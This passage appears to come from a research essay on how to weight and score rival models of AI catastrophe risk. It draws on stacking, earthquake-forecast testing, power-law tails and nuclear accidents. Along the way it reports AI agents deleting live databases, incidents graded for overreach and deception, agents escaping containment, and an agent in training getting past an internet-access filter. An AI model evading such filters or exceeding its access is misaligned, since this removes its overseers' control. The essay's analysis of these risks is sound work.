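The extremist is about ten times worse overall but still wins on the extreme cases. Those cases are extreme partly because the random part happened to be large, which nobody could have predicted. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how this encourages exaggeration. A forecaster who exaggerates is not penalized while the disaster fails to occur, because nobody is checking, and gets the credit if it does.

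This mistake is easy to make with AI incident databases because they contain only cases where something went wrong. If modellers compare only the probabilities each model gave to the recorded incidents, the most alarming model will tend to score best. In the three-model example, a fourth model that assigns a probability of 1 to a catastrophe every year would outscore Low, Middle and High if modellers counted only the years with catastrophes, but a single year without one would refute it if they used the full record.

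The remedy is to fix the periods in advance and score all of them, including the quiet ones. Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome is also safe, for example by examining every month in which a model's probability was above 10%. Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scoring rules for people who care mainly about extremes. These rules stay proper while giving more weight to the probabilities a forecast assigns to large events, although no proper score can guarantee that a forecast with the wrong far tail will score noticeably worse.

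### How stacking works

Stacking began as a way to combine single-number predictions. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it to whole probability distributions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Remove one observation and fit each model to the rest.
2. Record the probability that each fitted model gives to the missing observation, then repeat for every other observation.
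3. Find the weights, none negative and all adding up to one, that give the combined forecast the highest total log score on the missing observations.
4. Refit the models to all the data and combine them using those weights.

With n observations and weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the third step maximises

Σ ln(w₁ × p₁ᵢ + w₂ × p₂ᵢ + …)

where p₁ᵢ is the probability that the first model gave to observation i when it was left out, and the sum runs over all n observations. Leaving out the observation matters because a flexible model could otherwise score well just by having fitted it.

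Bayesian averaging compares the models only on the probability each assigns to the whole record. Stacking combines the models' probabilities for each observation before scoring the result, so a mixture can score better than every model in it.

The difference is clearest with the fair coin and the two models that wrongly put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. After 520 heads in 1,000 tosses, Bayesian weighting favours the 0.6 model by about 11 million to 1. Stacking gives that model a weight of 0.6 and the other a weight of 0.4, because the combined forecast is then 0.52, the observed share of heads.

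Statisticians call a problem closed if the true model is among the candidates, complete if a true model exists but is too complicated to use, and open if nobody can write the true model down. Yao and colleagues proposed their stacking method for open problems. In one test, the data came from a bell curve centred on 3.4, and the eight candidates were bell curves centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the data grew, Bayesian averaging ended up with all the weight on the curve centred on 3, while stacking kept a mixture, which predicted new data better except in extremely small samples.

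Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, prove that in M-complete problems the stacking weights approach those with the lowest expected loss as data accumulate. The proof does not apply to M-open problems, which they define more strictly as those where nobody can conceive of a true model. On their account, the weights describe a way of making predictions, so a stacking weight of 0.6 does not mean a 60% probability that the model is true.

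AI catastrophe looks like what statisticians call an M-open problem, since nobody thinks that the Low, Middle or High model is exactly right. But the theory behind stacking concerns large samples, and the incident record covers only a handful of years.

### Stacking Low, Middle and High

Low, Middle and High have fixed rates and need no fitting, so leaving out a year doesn't change their predictions. The calculation needs only the probability each model gives to a single year.

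| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 0.980 | 0.905 | 0.607 |
| Year with one catastrophe | 0.020 | 0.090 | 0.303 |

After four quiet years, stacking gives Low all the weight. Low predicted every year better than the other models, so moving any weight away from it would lower the score. The result would be the same after one quiet year or forty, so the weights alone do not show how much evidence supports them.

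If one of the four years had a catastrophe, stacking gives Low no weight, Middle about 0.56 and High about 0.44. The combined rate rises from 0.02 to 0.28 catastrophes a year, or fourteenfold. Under Bayesian averaging, the same change in the record raises the rate from 0.09 to 0.27, about threefold.

The jump would matter most to someone who relied on the stacked forecast beforehand. After three quiet years, that forecast would have given a 2% chance of one catastrophe in the fourth year, compared with 8% using Bayesian weights and 14% using equal weights.

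The weights are also much less certain than they look. If the modeller divides the same four years into 48 months, one of which has a catastrophe, the best weights become 0.62 on Middle and 0.38 on High. But 0.51 on Low and 0.49 on High scores almost exactly as well. The first mixture gives Low no weight and the second gives Middle none, yet both imply about 0.25 catastrophes a year. The record therefore provides some evidence about the combined rate, but almost none that would help the modeller choose which models to combine.

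Yao and colleagues acknowledge that stacking can be unstable in small samples. They found that their method of estimating the left-out scores performed poorly with fewer than five observations per model parameter. By that standard, four yearly observations would be too few for a model with even one adjustable parameter.

One remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for extreme weights. For example, the modeller could add the average of ln(w) over the three models to the total log score. Every model would then get a positive weight, because ln(w) falls to minus infinity as w approaches zero. A cruder remedy is shrinkage, which moves the stacked weights part of the way towards equal weights.

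Another method, which Yao and colleagues call pseudo-Bayesian model averaging, uses the ordinary Bayesian formula but replaces the likelihood with the product of the left-out probabilities. They add a bootstrap, which gives the observations random importance, recalculates the model weights, repeats this many times and averages the results. This usually pulls the weights away from zero and one, because it accounts for how another sample might have differed.

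| Method | Weights after four quiet years (Low, Middle, High) | Combined rate | Weights with one catastrophe (Low, Middle, High) | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging | 0.53, 0.39, 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.44, 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Stacking | 1, 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0, 0.56, 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Stacking with the penalty | 0.52, 0.34, 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.27, 0.32, 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Stacking, halfway to equal weights | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.17, 0.45, 0.39 | 0.24 |
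| Pseudo-Bayesian with bootstrap | 0.53, 0.39, 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21, 0.37, 0.42 | 0.25 |

All three remedies prevent the fourteenfold jump, but the bootstrap has no effect on the quiet record. Four identical years remain identical however the modeller reweights them, so the method cannot allow for a kind of year that has not happened yet. The other two remedies do allow for it, but only because the modeller chose the strength of the penalty or the shrinkage. Statisticians usually choose that strength by testing several values on spare data, but here there are no spare data. The choice therefore works like a prior, and the modeller should publish it as one.

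*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* tests a penalty of this kind on models written by a language model. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked an AI system to write 250 statistical models for each of three tasks, predicting the yearly losses of US counties from hurricanes, inland flooding and wildfires. Each task had 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. Their penalty pulled the weights towards the Bayesian weights instead of towards equal weights.

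In every task, Bayesian averaging put at least 99.8% of the weight on one model, while stacking divided it among two or three. In the hurricane task, stacking gave almost no weight to the model that had received all of it under Bayesian averaging. The two methods still forecast about equally well. For hurricanes, the log scores on the test counties were −5.98 for Bayesian averaging and −6.00 for stacking.

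Bhide and colleagues conclude that stacking better represents uncertainty about the models without losing accuracy. Their results also show that 20 observations do little to determine the weights, since sets with almost no models in common predicted equally well. Anyone who uses a language model to produce many catastrophe models quickly will face the same problem, with far fewer than 20 catastrophes to learn from.

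### How seismologists test rival forecasts

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international project, runs the most thorough public tests of rival models for rare, damaging events. Before a test begins, the organisers fix the region, the minimum magnitude and the official source of earthquake data. Modellers submit forecasts, or software that produces them, and cannot change either afterwards. A forecast gives the expected number of earthquakes in each of thousands of bins, which are small ranges of location, time and magnitude.

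CSEP first checks each model on its own. The number test compares the observed number of earthquakes with the forecast number, using the Poisson distribution. A spatial test simulates many earthquake records from the model and calculates the probability of each record's locations under the model. If the real locations are less probable than those in nearly all the simulated records, the model fails. A similar test covers magnitudes. CSEP then ranks the models by likelihood and other scores.

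Taroni and colleagues report the results for Italy from 2009 to 2014. Four models issued a new forecast every day, and 97 earthquakes counted towards the results. The best model, which simulates how earthquakes trigger aftershocks, predicted 14% too many earthquakes and passed all three tests. Another predicted 342 times too many because of a software bug. Its developers fixed the bug during the test, but under the rules the corrected version could not count.

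The five-year forecasts were tested against only 14 earthquakes, ten of them connected with one series of shocks in 2012. All 19 models predicted too few. The best model used maps of geological faults, while most models based on recent instrument readings did badly. In California, a model based on recent small earthquakes had outperformed the others. Because a method can rank first on one short record and near the bottom on another, there is good reason not to rely on a ranking of AI catastrophe models based on a single developer's incidents.

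Clustering also makes the tests less reliable. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (Werner, Zechar and colleagues, 2010) counted Italian earthquakes in twenty five-year periods. The average was 8.55 and the variance 23.73, whereas the two are equal in a Poisson distribution. Four of the twenty counts fell outside the range that should contain 95% of them. A number test that assumes a Poisson distribution will therefore reject good models too often.

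Even with plenty of data, the best model can depend on the scoring rule. In *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024) scored three earthquake models for Italy and two combinations of them on nearly 50 million forecasts. One of the combinations came first on a score based on the Poisson likelihood, but a single model did best on squared error. Both scores are sound for forecasts of an expected number, but they weight errors differently depending on the rate. Modellers therefore need to choose a score before they see the results, based on the decision it will inform.

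### Combining the earthquake models

*Bayesian Forecast Evaluation and Ensemble Earthquake Forecasting* (Marzocchi, Zechar and Jordan, 2012) proposes ways to weight earthquake forecasting models and applies them to California. One method uses Bayesian probabilities. Another, score model averaging, makes each weight inversely proportional to the absolute value of the model's log likelihood. The paper also adjusts the weights for correlations between models.

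The two methods can weight models very differently. If two models have log likelihoods of −100 and −110, the Bayesian odds are about 22,000 to 1, but score model averaging gives only 1.1 to 1. In the Italian daily test, the Bayesian combination did about as well as the best single model, which was a good result because nobody knew in advance which model would be best. Score model averaging did slightly worse because it gave the best model less weight.

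After four years with no events, score model averaging gives more extreme weights than Bayesian averaging, although it looks like the more cautious choice for AI. The log likelihoods of Low, Middle and High are then −0.08, −0.4 and −2, and their inverses give weights of 0.81, 0.16 and 0.03. These weights would be the same after one quiet year or forty, because each log likelihood is proportional to the time elapsed. The method worked on 97 earthquakes, but it can be a poor one for a record with no events.

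Molchan (2011), in *On the Testing of Seismicity Models*, criticises the likelihood tests on other grounds. CSEP's bins are so small that most contain no earthquakes and the rest usually contain one. Molchan shows that with bins this small, some wrong models will pass a likelihood test more than half the time, however much data accumulates, because the test effectively checks one average over all the bins, and a wrong model can get that average right.

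He also shows that two models can each be rejected in favour of the other. For example, there might be 300 earthquakes and two models that agree everywhere except in two places. One predicts 5.7 earthquakes in the north and 0.3 in the south, while the other predicts the reverse. If three occur in each place, the north-south difference is much smaller than either model predicts. CSEP's test for comparing two models would therefore reject each in favour of the other, although both fit the data equally badly.

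Molchan recommends larger bins, chosen to match the features of the forecast that matter for its use. This advice applies to AI incidents because dividing METR's 44 incidents by developer, month and type of behaviour would leave most bins with zero or one incident. Yearly counts of a few broad types, chosen before anyone looks at the data, would give a likelihood test a better chance of detecting a wrong model.

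## Using the size of incidents as well as their number

A count treats an incident that cost $1 million the same as one that cost $500 million. This wastes information if the frequency of incidents falls with size in a regular way, because the common small ones would then show how often to expect the rare large ones. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, found such a regularity in wars in the first half of the twentieth century. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* infers from this that small and catastrophic wars do not differ in any fundamental statistical way, since a single mathematical function gives the likelihood of both. If AI incidents behaved like this, modellers could estimate the rate of catastrophes before one occurred.

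### Extrapolating from small incidents

Richardson's function is a power law. To fit one, statisticians choose a threshold u, keep only the events at least that large, and write the chance that an event exceeds size x as

P(size > x) = (x / u)^(−α)

where α is the tail exponent. With an exponent of 1, one event in 10 is more than ten times the threshold and one in 1,000 is more than a thousand times the threshold. Lower exponents mean heavier tails, in which very large events are less rare. A power law also fixes the escalation probability at every size. If an incident that reaches $1 million has a 1 in 10 chance of passing $10 million, one that reaches $10 million has the same chance of passing $100 million.

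With n events above the threshold, the usual estimate is

α = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / u)

and its standard error is about α / √n. Suppose that 20 incidents in four years each cost at least $1 million, and that the estimated exponent is 1. The standard error is then 0.22. California's financial definition of a catastrophe, $1 billion in damages, is 1,000 times the threshold.

| Exponent | Chance of exceeding $10 million | Chance of exceeding $1 billion | Catastrophes a year |
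|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 (one standard error below) | 1 in 6 | 1 in 210 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 |
| 1.22 (one standard error above) | 1 in 17 | 1 in 4,700 | 0.001 |

The estimated chance of a catastrophe varies by a factor of about 22 within one standard error either way, and by a factor of more than 400 across a 95% interval. Narrowing the one-standard-error range to a factor of 2 would take about 400 incidents.

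Even so, the sizes of 20 incidents can separate rival models well. Suppose Low, Middle and High all use the power law and a rate of five such incidents a year. To produce their yearly rates of catastrophe, Low needs an exponent of 0.80, Middle 0.57 and High 0.33. The 20 sizes then favour Low over Middle by about 9 to 1, as much as 28 quiet years would, and Low over High by more than 3,500 to 1.

But the largest of the 20 incidents would typically cost about $30 million, so the modellers have to assume that the power law continues to sizes more than thirty times larger. Other curves look similar over the observed range. One is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. If its median is $1 million and the incidents above that have the same average logarithm as before, the chance that a given one of them exceeds $1 billion is about 1 in 28 million. Twenty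 incidents would typically favour the correct curve by only 3 to 1 or 6 to 1. The standard error does not measure the uncertainty about which curve is correct, which is much larger.

### What scores cannot show about the tail

One might hope to settle the shape of the tail by scoring the models on more data. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no proper score can be relied on to do this. Write S(F, G) for the expected score of a forecast F when sizes really follow the distribution G, with lower scores being better. Suppose some possible forecast F has a heavier tail than G. Then for every positive number ε, however small, there is a forecast F* with the same tail exponent as F for which

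|S(F*, G) − S(G, G)| ≤ ε

In words, a forecast can be badly wrong about the tail and still score almost as well as the truth.

The proof mixes a small share of F into G. Far enough into the tail, the heavier component dominates however small its share, so the mixture has F's exponent. Shrinking the share brings the expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible score. For instance, suppose the true exponent is 2 and a forecast replaces 0.1% of the true distribution with a power law whose exponent is 0.5. This forecast overstates the probability of an incident at least 1,000 times the threshold by a factor of 33, and of one at least a million times the threshold by a factor of a million. Yet its expected log score is only about 0.00006 worse per incident, so it would take around 40,000 incidents to build up a Bayes factor of 10 against it.

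Asking modellers to state only the exponent doesn't help, because no scoring function always gives the true exponent the best expected score. The same is true of the variance, but evaluators can score forecasts of the mean and the mean square, then calculate the variance from them. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, the tail exponent can't be calculated in this way from any finite list of well-behaved quantities.

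A near tie in scores is therefore no evidence that two models agree about catastrophes. Bayesian weights and stacking weights both depend on log scores, so small incidents can determine either set almost entirely. The theorem is consistent with the strong result for Low over High, because both of those models assume a single power law, with no second component. If a modeller instead thinks that catastrophes have a rare cause of their own, small incidents barely test the part of the model that describes that cause.

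Threshold-weighted scores are a partial remedy. The best known adds up Brier scores for every size z above some chosen size r:

∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz, for z from r upwards

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the size is at most z, y is the observed size, and the bracket equals 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. This is one of the proper weighted scores that Lerch and colleagues recommend, so the theorem applies to it too. Weighted scores can also be hard to use when there are few large events. In simulations reported in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022), threshold-weighted scores distinguished good tails from bad ones quite well, but the related outcome-weighted scores became less able to do so as fewer observations passed the threshold. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes a trade-off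 between accuracy on common outcomes and on extreme ones when models are fitted with weighted scores, and combines weighted and unweighted scores to manage it.

A test of tail calibration checks one model at a time instead of ranking several. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) introduces a general version, and finds that a forecast can be well calibrated overall without being calibrated in the tail. If a model gives an exponent of 1, about 2 of the 20 incidents should exceed $10 million. Comparing this with the actual count tests the model, though only weakly. The expected number above $100 million is only 0.2, so the record can hardly test the model at that size.

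Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that users seldom need the exponent itself. They may instead want a high quantile, such as the loss that only 1 incident in 100 exceeds, or the average loss beyond that point, and forecasters can be scored on these. A regulator could also ask directly for the probability of a $1 billion incident and score the answers with an ordinary log score. This seems the right question to ask, but testing the answers still requires large incidents.

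### Wars since 1823

Interstate wars provide a much longer record of sizes. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, asked whether the relative scarcity of large wars since 1945 reflects a real change. A later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), sets out the analysis. The data contain 95 wars from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, the tail exponent is 0.53 with a standard error of 0.07. (Clauset gives 1.53, because his exponent describes the probability density, which falls faster by one power.) A goodness-of-fit test found no evidence of a poor fit, with a p-value of 0.78. The fitted curve implies about 0.8 wars among the 51 at least as large as the Second World War, which had 16.6 million battle deaths, and this is consistent with the one observed.

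Clauset then defined a large war as one in the top quarter, with at least 26,625 deaths. There were 19 between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only 5 between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could explain the difference, he kept the historical dates and repeatedly drew a new size for each war at random from the historical sizes. In 62% of these simulated histories, some period of at least 64 years had five or fewer large wars. So we should expect a long peace somewhere in the record even if nothing has changed.

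Clauset also calculated how long the peace would have to last to count as evidence of a change. If large wars continued at one every 12.8 years, it would have to last about 100 more years after 2003, according to the chapter. He gives a range of 100 to 140 years in the Nautilus interview *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*. Even with no large wars at all, the chapter puts the date only a few decades earlier. By 2103, a constant rate would have produced about 22 large wars since 1940, against about 13 if the peace continued. An AI developer who claims to have roughly halved the rate of severe incidents might need a similar number of incidents to prove it from the record alone. Other evidence can shorten the wait. Clauset says a model with information about who fought, where and why might need fewer years.

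The result also depends on how one measures size. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, use battle deaths per 100,000 people in the world, which suits estimating one person's chance of dying in a war. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces an apparent decline. For AI, the measure should match the definition of catastrophe. If catastrophe means $1 billion in damages, modellers should fit losses in dollars and account for the growing use of AI when modelling the rate of incidents.

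### Nuclear accidents and dragon kings

Nuclear power is a closer analogy to AI because engineers change the plants after accidents. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, adding $6 million per death. It fitted the tail of the cost distribution only above $20 million, since smaller accidents are often missing from the record. The rate of accidents above that threshold fell from the 1970s, dropped further after Chernobyl in 1986, and then settled at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide.

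The sizes of the accidents are less reassuring. Among accidents above the threshold, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that reforms after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island reduced moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones, although better reporting of small accidents may explain part of the change. Anyone who looked only at the number of accidents and their median cost would have missed the heavier tail.

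The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents. A power law with an exponent below 1 has no finite average, so the expected yearly loss depends on the largest accident that could happen, which can't be determined from the record. Wheatley and colleagues put the yearly loss at about $1.5 billion if nothing worse than Fukushima is possible, and $5.5 billion if an accident could be ten times worse.

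Wheatley and colleagues also claim that the largest accidents depart from the fitted tail. They call these accidents dragon kings, meaning extreme events that come from a different process (such as a runaway series of failures) than smaller ones. The evidence is better for radiation than for cost. On a logarithmic scale of radiation released, 15 accidents passed their threshold, and four of these (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym) form a cluster well above the line through the others. A model with a separate group for the extremes fitted better than one without, with a p-value of 0.04. For cost, tests of the three largest accidents gave p-values of around 0.1. The costliest accidents still lay close to a straight line, so Wheatley and colleagues kept a power law for cost, and also tried a version with an exponent of 0.4 above $1.1 billion.

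*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) applies other tests and concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings. This seems too confident, because there are only four extreme radiation releases and Wheatley and colleagues chose a test to suit the cluster after seeing it. Three Mile Island and Kyshtym stand out for radiation but not for cost, so whether an accident is a dragon king depends on how one measures it.

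The forecasts have also changed. The 2015 paper gives a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), a summary based on 216 events, gives a period of 60 to 150 years instead, as does the 2017 journal version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*.

These statistics have still been useful for checking engineers' models. According to Wheatley and colleagues, studies of past accidents almost universally find a higher risk than probabilistic safety analysis, which adds up the probabilities of failure scenarios. Specialists reply that most of these safety analyses are limited in scope, often covering only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant. If so, the gap between the two risk estimates roughly measures what the scenarios leave out.

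### Which AI incidents belong on one curve

Extrapolating from small incidents to large ones is easiest to defend when they happen in the same way and differ only in what is at stake. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which AI coding agents deleted companies' live databases or wiped users' home directories. The same mistaken command could destroy a test file or a bank's records, depending on what the agent could reach. Past losses of this kind are a reasonable guide to larger ones, at least up to the loss of the most valuable system that anyone lets an agent control.

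Losing control of a superintelligence would differ from the recorded incidents in more than size. ASI-PATH requires an AI that repeatedly improves itself, and incidents such as deleted databases don't show whether that is possible, however many there are. METR judged that a determined effort could shut down any escaped agent. As long as that is true, a curve fitted to containment failures will overstate the chance of a takeover. If agents later become able to resist, the same curve could badly understate it, since the data would come from a time when people could always stop them. The curve might fit the small incidents perfectly in both periods despite these errors.

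A catastrophe could also come from many ordinary failures at once. Xu and colleagues consider an insurer whose customers all use the same AI model. Separate failures average out over enough customers, but a faulty update would affect everyone. If this happens with probability q, the variance of the average loss per customer never falls below about

q × (1 − q) × (average loss with a faulty update − average loss without one)²

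Suppose the probability of a faulty update is 1% a year, and the average loss per customer is $100 in a year without one and $10,000 in a year with one. The expected loss per customer is $199, and the standard deviation of the average loss is about $985, even with millions of customers. The insurer would wait a century on average for a faulty update, and until then its claims would contain no trace of the main risk.

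Modellers can deal with this by fitting separate tails to incidents with different causes and adding a term for causes that have not yet produced any incidents. Carpenter and colleagues model AI losses as a compound Poisson process, in which a random number of events each cause a loss of random size. They point out that even this simple model needs a distribution of losses, which requires some idea of what could go wrong.

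Using incident size also requires a consistent scale. METR grades incidents for overreach and deception, but nobody can say that one grade is ten times as severe as another. Each step on the International Nuclear Event Scale is supposed to represent roughly a tenfold increase in severity, but Wheatley and colleagues found that cost rose by a factor of only about 2.7 per step. Fukushima, which received the maximum score of 7, would have needed a score between 10 and 11 to match its cost.

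Measuring size by money lost avoids this problem, but Xu and colleagues note that AI agents have no history of settled insurance claims, so they assign losses using written rules. They tested their pricing on 25,000 simulated episodes and also used records of 1,000 real coding tasks. Human experts accepted the assigned losses in 295 of 300 cases, which suggests that the rules are sensible but can't show how often very large losses occur. In the coding tasks, stepping in before risky actions reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. That figure also depends on the assigned losses, which Xu and colleagues intend insurers to replace with real claims once these exist.

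## Weighting when the underlying rates change

Low, Middle and High assume constant annual rates, which simplifies the arithmetic but is implausible for AI. A fourth model, Rising, starts at Low's rate of 0.02 catastrophes a year and doubles it annually. Over the four years of the record, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.30 under Rising (0.02 + 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.16) and 0.08 under Low. Four years without a catastrophe therefore favour Low over Rising by only 1.25 to 1. In the fifth year, the expected number is still 0.02 under Low but 0.32 under Rising.

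Write mA and mB for the numbers of catastrophes that models A and B expected over the whole record. If none occurred, the Bayes factor for A over B is

e^(mB − mA)

This formula uses only the two totals, so the result doesn't depend on how a model spreads its total over the years or how many catastrophes it predicts for next year. But a decision about next year depends on that prediction.

| Model | Expected in four years | Weight after four quiet years | Expected in year five |
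|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.1 |
| High | 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Rising | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

These weights start from a prior of one quarter for each model. The combined forecast for year five is 0.16 catastrophes, compared with 0.09 without Rising, and Rising accounts for about three fifths of the 0.16. Rising fits the record slightly better than Middle, although it predicts three times as many catastrophes in the coming year. A model that matched Low for four years and then predicted five catastrophes in the fifth would be a worse case, because its Bayes factor against Low would be exactly 1.

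Waiting for more data is a poor way to find out whether Low or Rising is right. After seven years without a catastrophe, the odds would favor Low over Rising by 10 to 1, but if Rising were correct, the chance of getting through those years without one would be only 8%.

When rates change, the timing of a catastrophe also affects the models' weights. A catastrophe in the first year would leave Low ahead by 1.25 to 1, because it was equally likely under both models. One in the fourth year would favour Rising by 6.4 to 1.

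Precursors can reveal growth sooner. If there are 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years, those counts are about 42 times as likely under a model with matching yearly rates as under a constant rate of 3.75 a year. But growth in precursors implies the same growth in catastrophes only if the probability of escalation stays constant, and better reporting can produce a similar pattern.

Past fit is informative about the future when the models made different predictions for the period on record and the source of that difference will still determine what happens next. Low and High meet both conditions if their rates are constant, since each model uses a single rate to predict both past and future. Low and Rising differ in growth, which had barely begun to matter by year four. Bostrom's patient AI is an even harder case, because a model built on it can make the same predictions as Low for every year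 until the last.

### What changes the rate for AI

The catastrophe rate is a product of three things, each of which can move separately:

catastrophe rate = exposure × precursors per use × escalation probability

Suppose that in one year use doubles, better safeguards cut precursors per use by a third, and more capable systems raise the escalation probability by half. The catastrophe rate then doubles, as it does in Rising, but the number of precursors rises by only a third. Someone who tracked only precursors would badly underestimate the growth in the catastrophe rate.

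Exposure is the easiest of the three to track, and it can grow quickly. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that one kind of chatbot conversation tripled between 2024 and 2025.

Capability has grown faster. METR measures it by how long a task takes a skilled human, and reports the task length at which an AI system has a 50% success rate. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though METR later corrected recent values downwards by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure that requires an 80% success rate. At that pace the task length grows about sevenfold in a year. Most of a four-year record therefore comes from systems much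 weaker than those that will produce the fifth year's events.

Nobody knows how task length affects the chance of a catastrophe. If agents become able to withstand a determined effort to shut them down, the escalation probability could rise sharply with no sign of it in earlier incidents. METR thought this ability was well beyond the agents on its list.

Safeguards, by contrast, lower the rate. If developers have since added the safety filters and real-time monitoring that were missing in the incidents of summer 2026, an estimate of the present rate based on those incidents will be too high.

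The last source of change is people's response to the incidents themselves. A geological fault does not change its behaviour because seismologists have recorded an earthquake, but AI developers do change theirs after an incident. On 18 August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, Press Trust of India reported, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Within days, OpenAI said that it would pause all other training, testing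 and use with tools for its most capable models. (The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites.)

A pause in AI development changes the rate at which precursors occur, and modellers who ignore this will treat a period without precursors as stronger evidence than it is. For example, one model might predict 10 precursors a year and a rival 2, with four fifths of them coming from training and testing the most capable systems. If that work stops for two months and no precursor occurs, a calculation that ignores the pause favours the rival by 3.8 to 1. Allowing for the pause reduces the ratio to 1.3 to 1.

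Pauses also break the assumption that incidents occur independently, because one incident now lowers the chance of another for a while. Developers do stop when something goes badly wrong, which is arguably a reason to trust models with low escalation probabilities. However, the September incident came only about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. A single incident can't show whether August's precautions had lowered the rate.

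### Forgetting old evidence

If old data describe a world that no longer exists, an obvious remedy is to give them less influence. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler did this in 2010 with dynamic model averaging, which adds a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1 to the Bayesian formula:

new weight ∝ (old weight)^λ × likelihood of the latest year

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian averaging, and setting it to 0 uses only the latest year. *Forecasting nominal exchange rates using a dynamic model averaging framework* applies the method to currencies, where it is unclear which economic variables matter and they may change over time. Currency forecasters constantly get new data, but records of AI incidents are sparse, so forgetting old data does much more harm when forecasting AI catastrophes.

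With λ at 0.7 a year, about half of a year's evidence remains after two years and a quarter after four. Each quiet year adds 0.48 to the logarithm of Low's odds over High, and forgetting shrinks what was there before. The sum approaches

0.48 / (1 − 0.7) = 1.6

and e^1.6 is about 5. So an endless quiet record can never favour Low over High by more than about 5 to 1, which is less than four quiet years provide without forgetting. For Low over Middle, the limit is 1.3 to 1. A modeller who wanted a long quiet record to be able to reach 20 to 1 for Low over High would need a factor of at least 0.84.

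The method discounts catastrophes just as quickly. A catastrophe multiplies the odds of High over Low by 25, but four years later that factor would have shrunk to 2.2. Giving a disaster so little weight after four years would be odd unless something had clearly changed in the meantime.

Forgetting barely helps with Rising either, because the old years held almost no evidence for choosing between Low and Rising. With λ at 0.7, four quiet years favour Low by 1.21 to 1, instead of 1.25 to 1 without forgetting.

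Dynamic model averaging also applies forgetting inside each model. *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* describes a version in which the forecaster divides the variance of each estimate by λ before adding new data. If a rate has a gamma distribution, the forecaster does this by multiplying both a and b by λ, which keeps the mean the same and widens the spread. A year without incidents then adds 1 to b.

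Forgetting can sharply lower a model's estimated rate after a run of quiet years. In the version of Middle with a Gamma(1, 10) prior, the mean starts at 0.1 catastrophes a year. Ten quiet years lower it to 0.05 without forgetting, but to 0.008 with λ at 0.7. A modeller who used forgetting to stay alert to change would end up with a rate of less than one catastrophe a century. This happens because forgetting discards the prior, which was the only thing keeping the estimate up, and the recent data contain no events.

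It is better to forget towards the original prior than towards nothing. *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection* proposes a method of this kind, in which an unexpected observation moves the starting point for the next estimate back towards the initial prior, and an expected one moves it towards the estimate learned from the data so far. If Middle's builder moves 30% of the way back to Gamma(1, 10) each year, the mean never falls below 0.075, however many years pass without an incident. This floor comes from the prior, so it is only as well justified as the builder's choice of 0.1 for the prior mean.

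### Switching between models

Fixed Share, which Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced, keeps every model in play. The modeller first updates the weights with Bayes' rule and then redistributes a small part α of the total:

new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α / number of models

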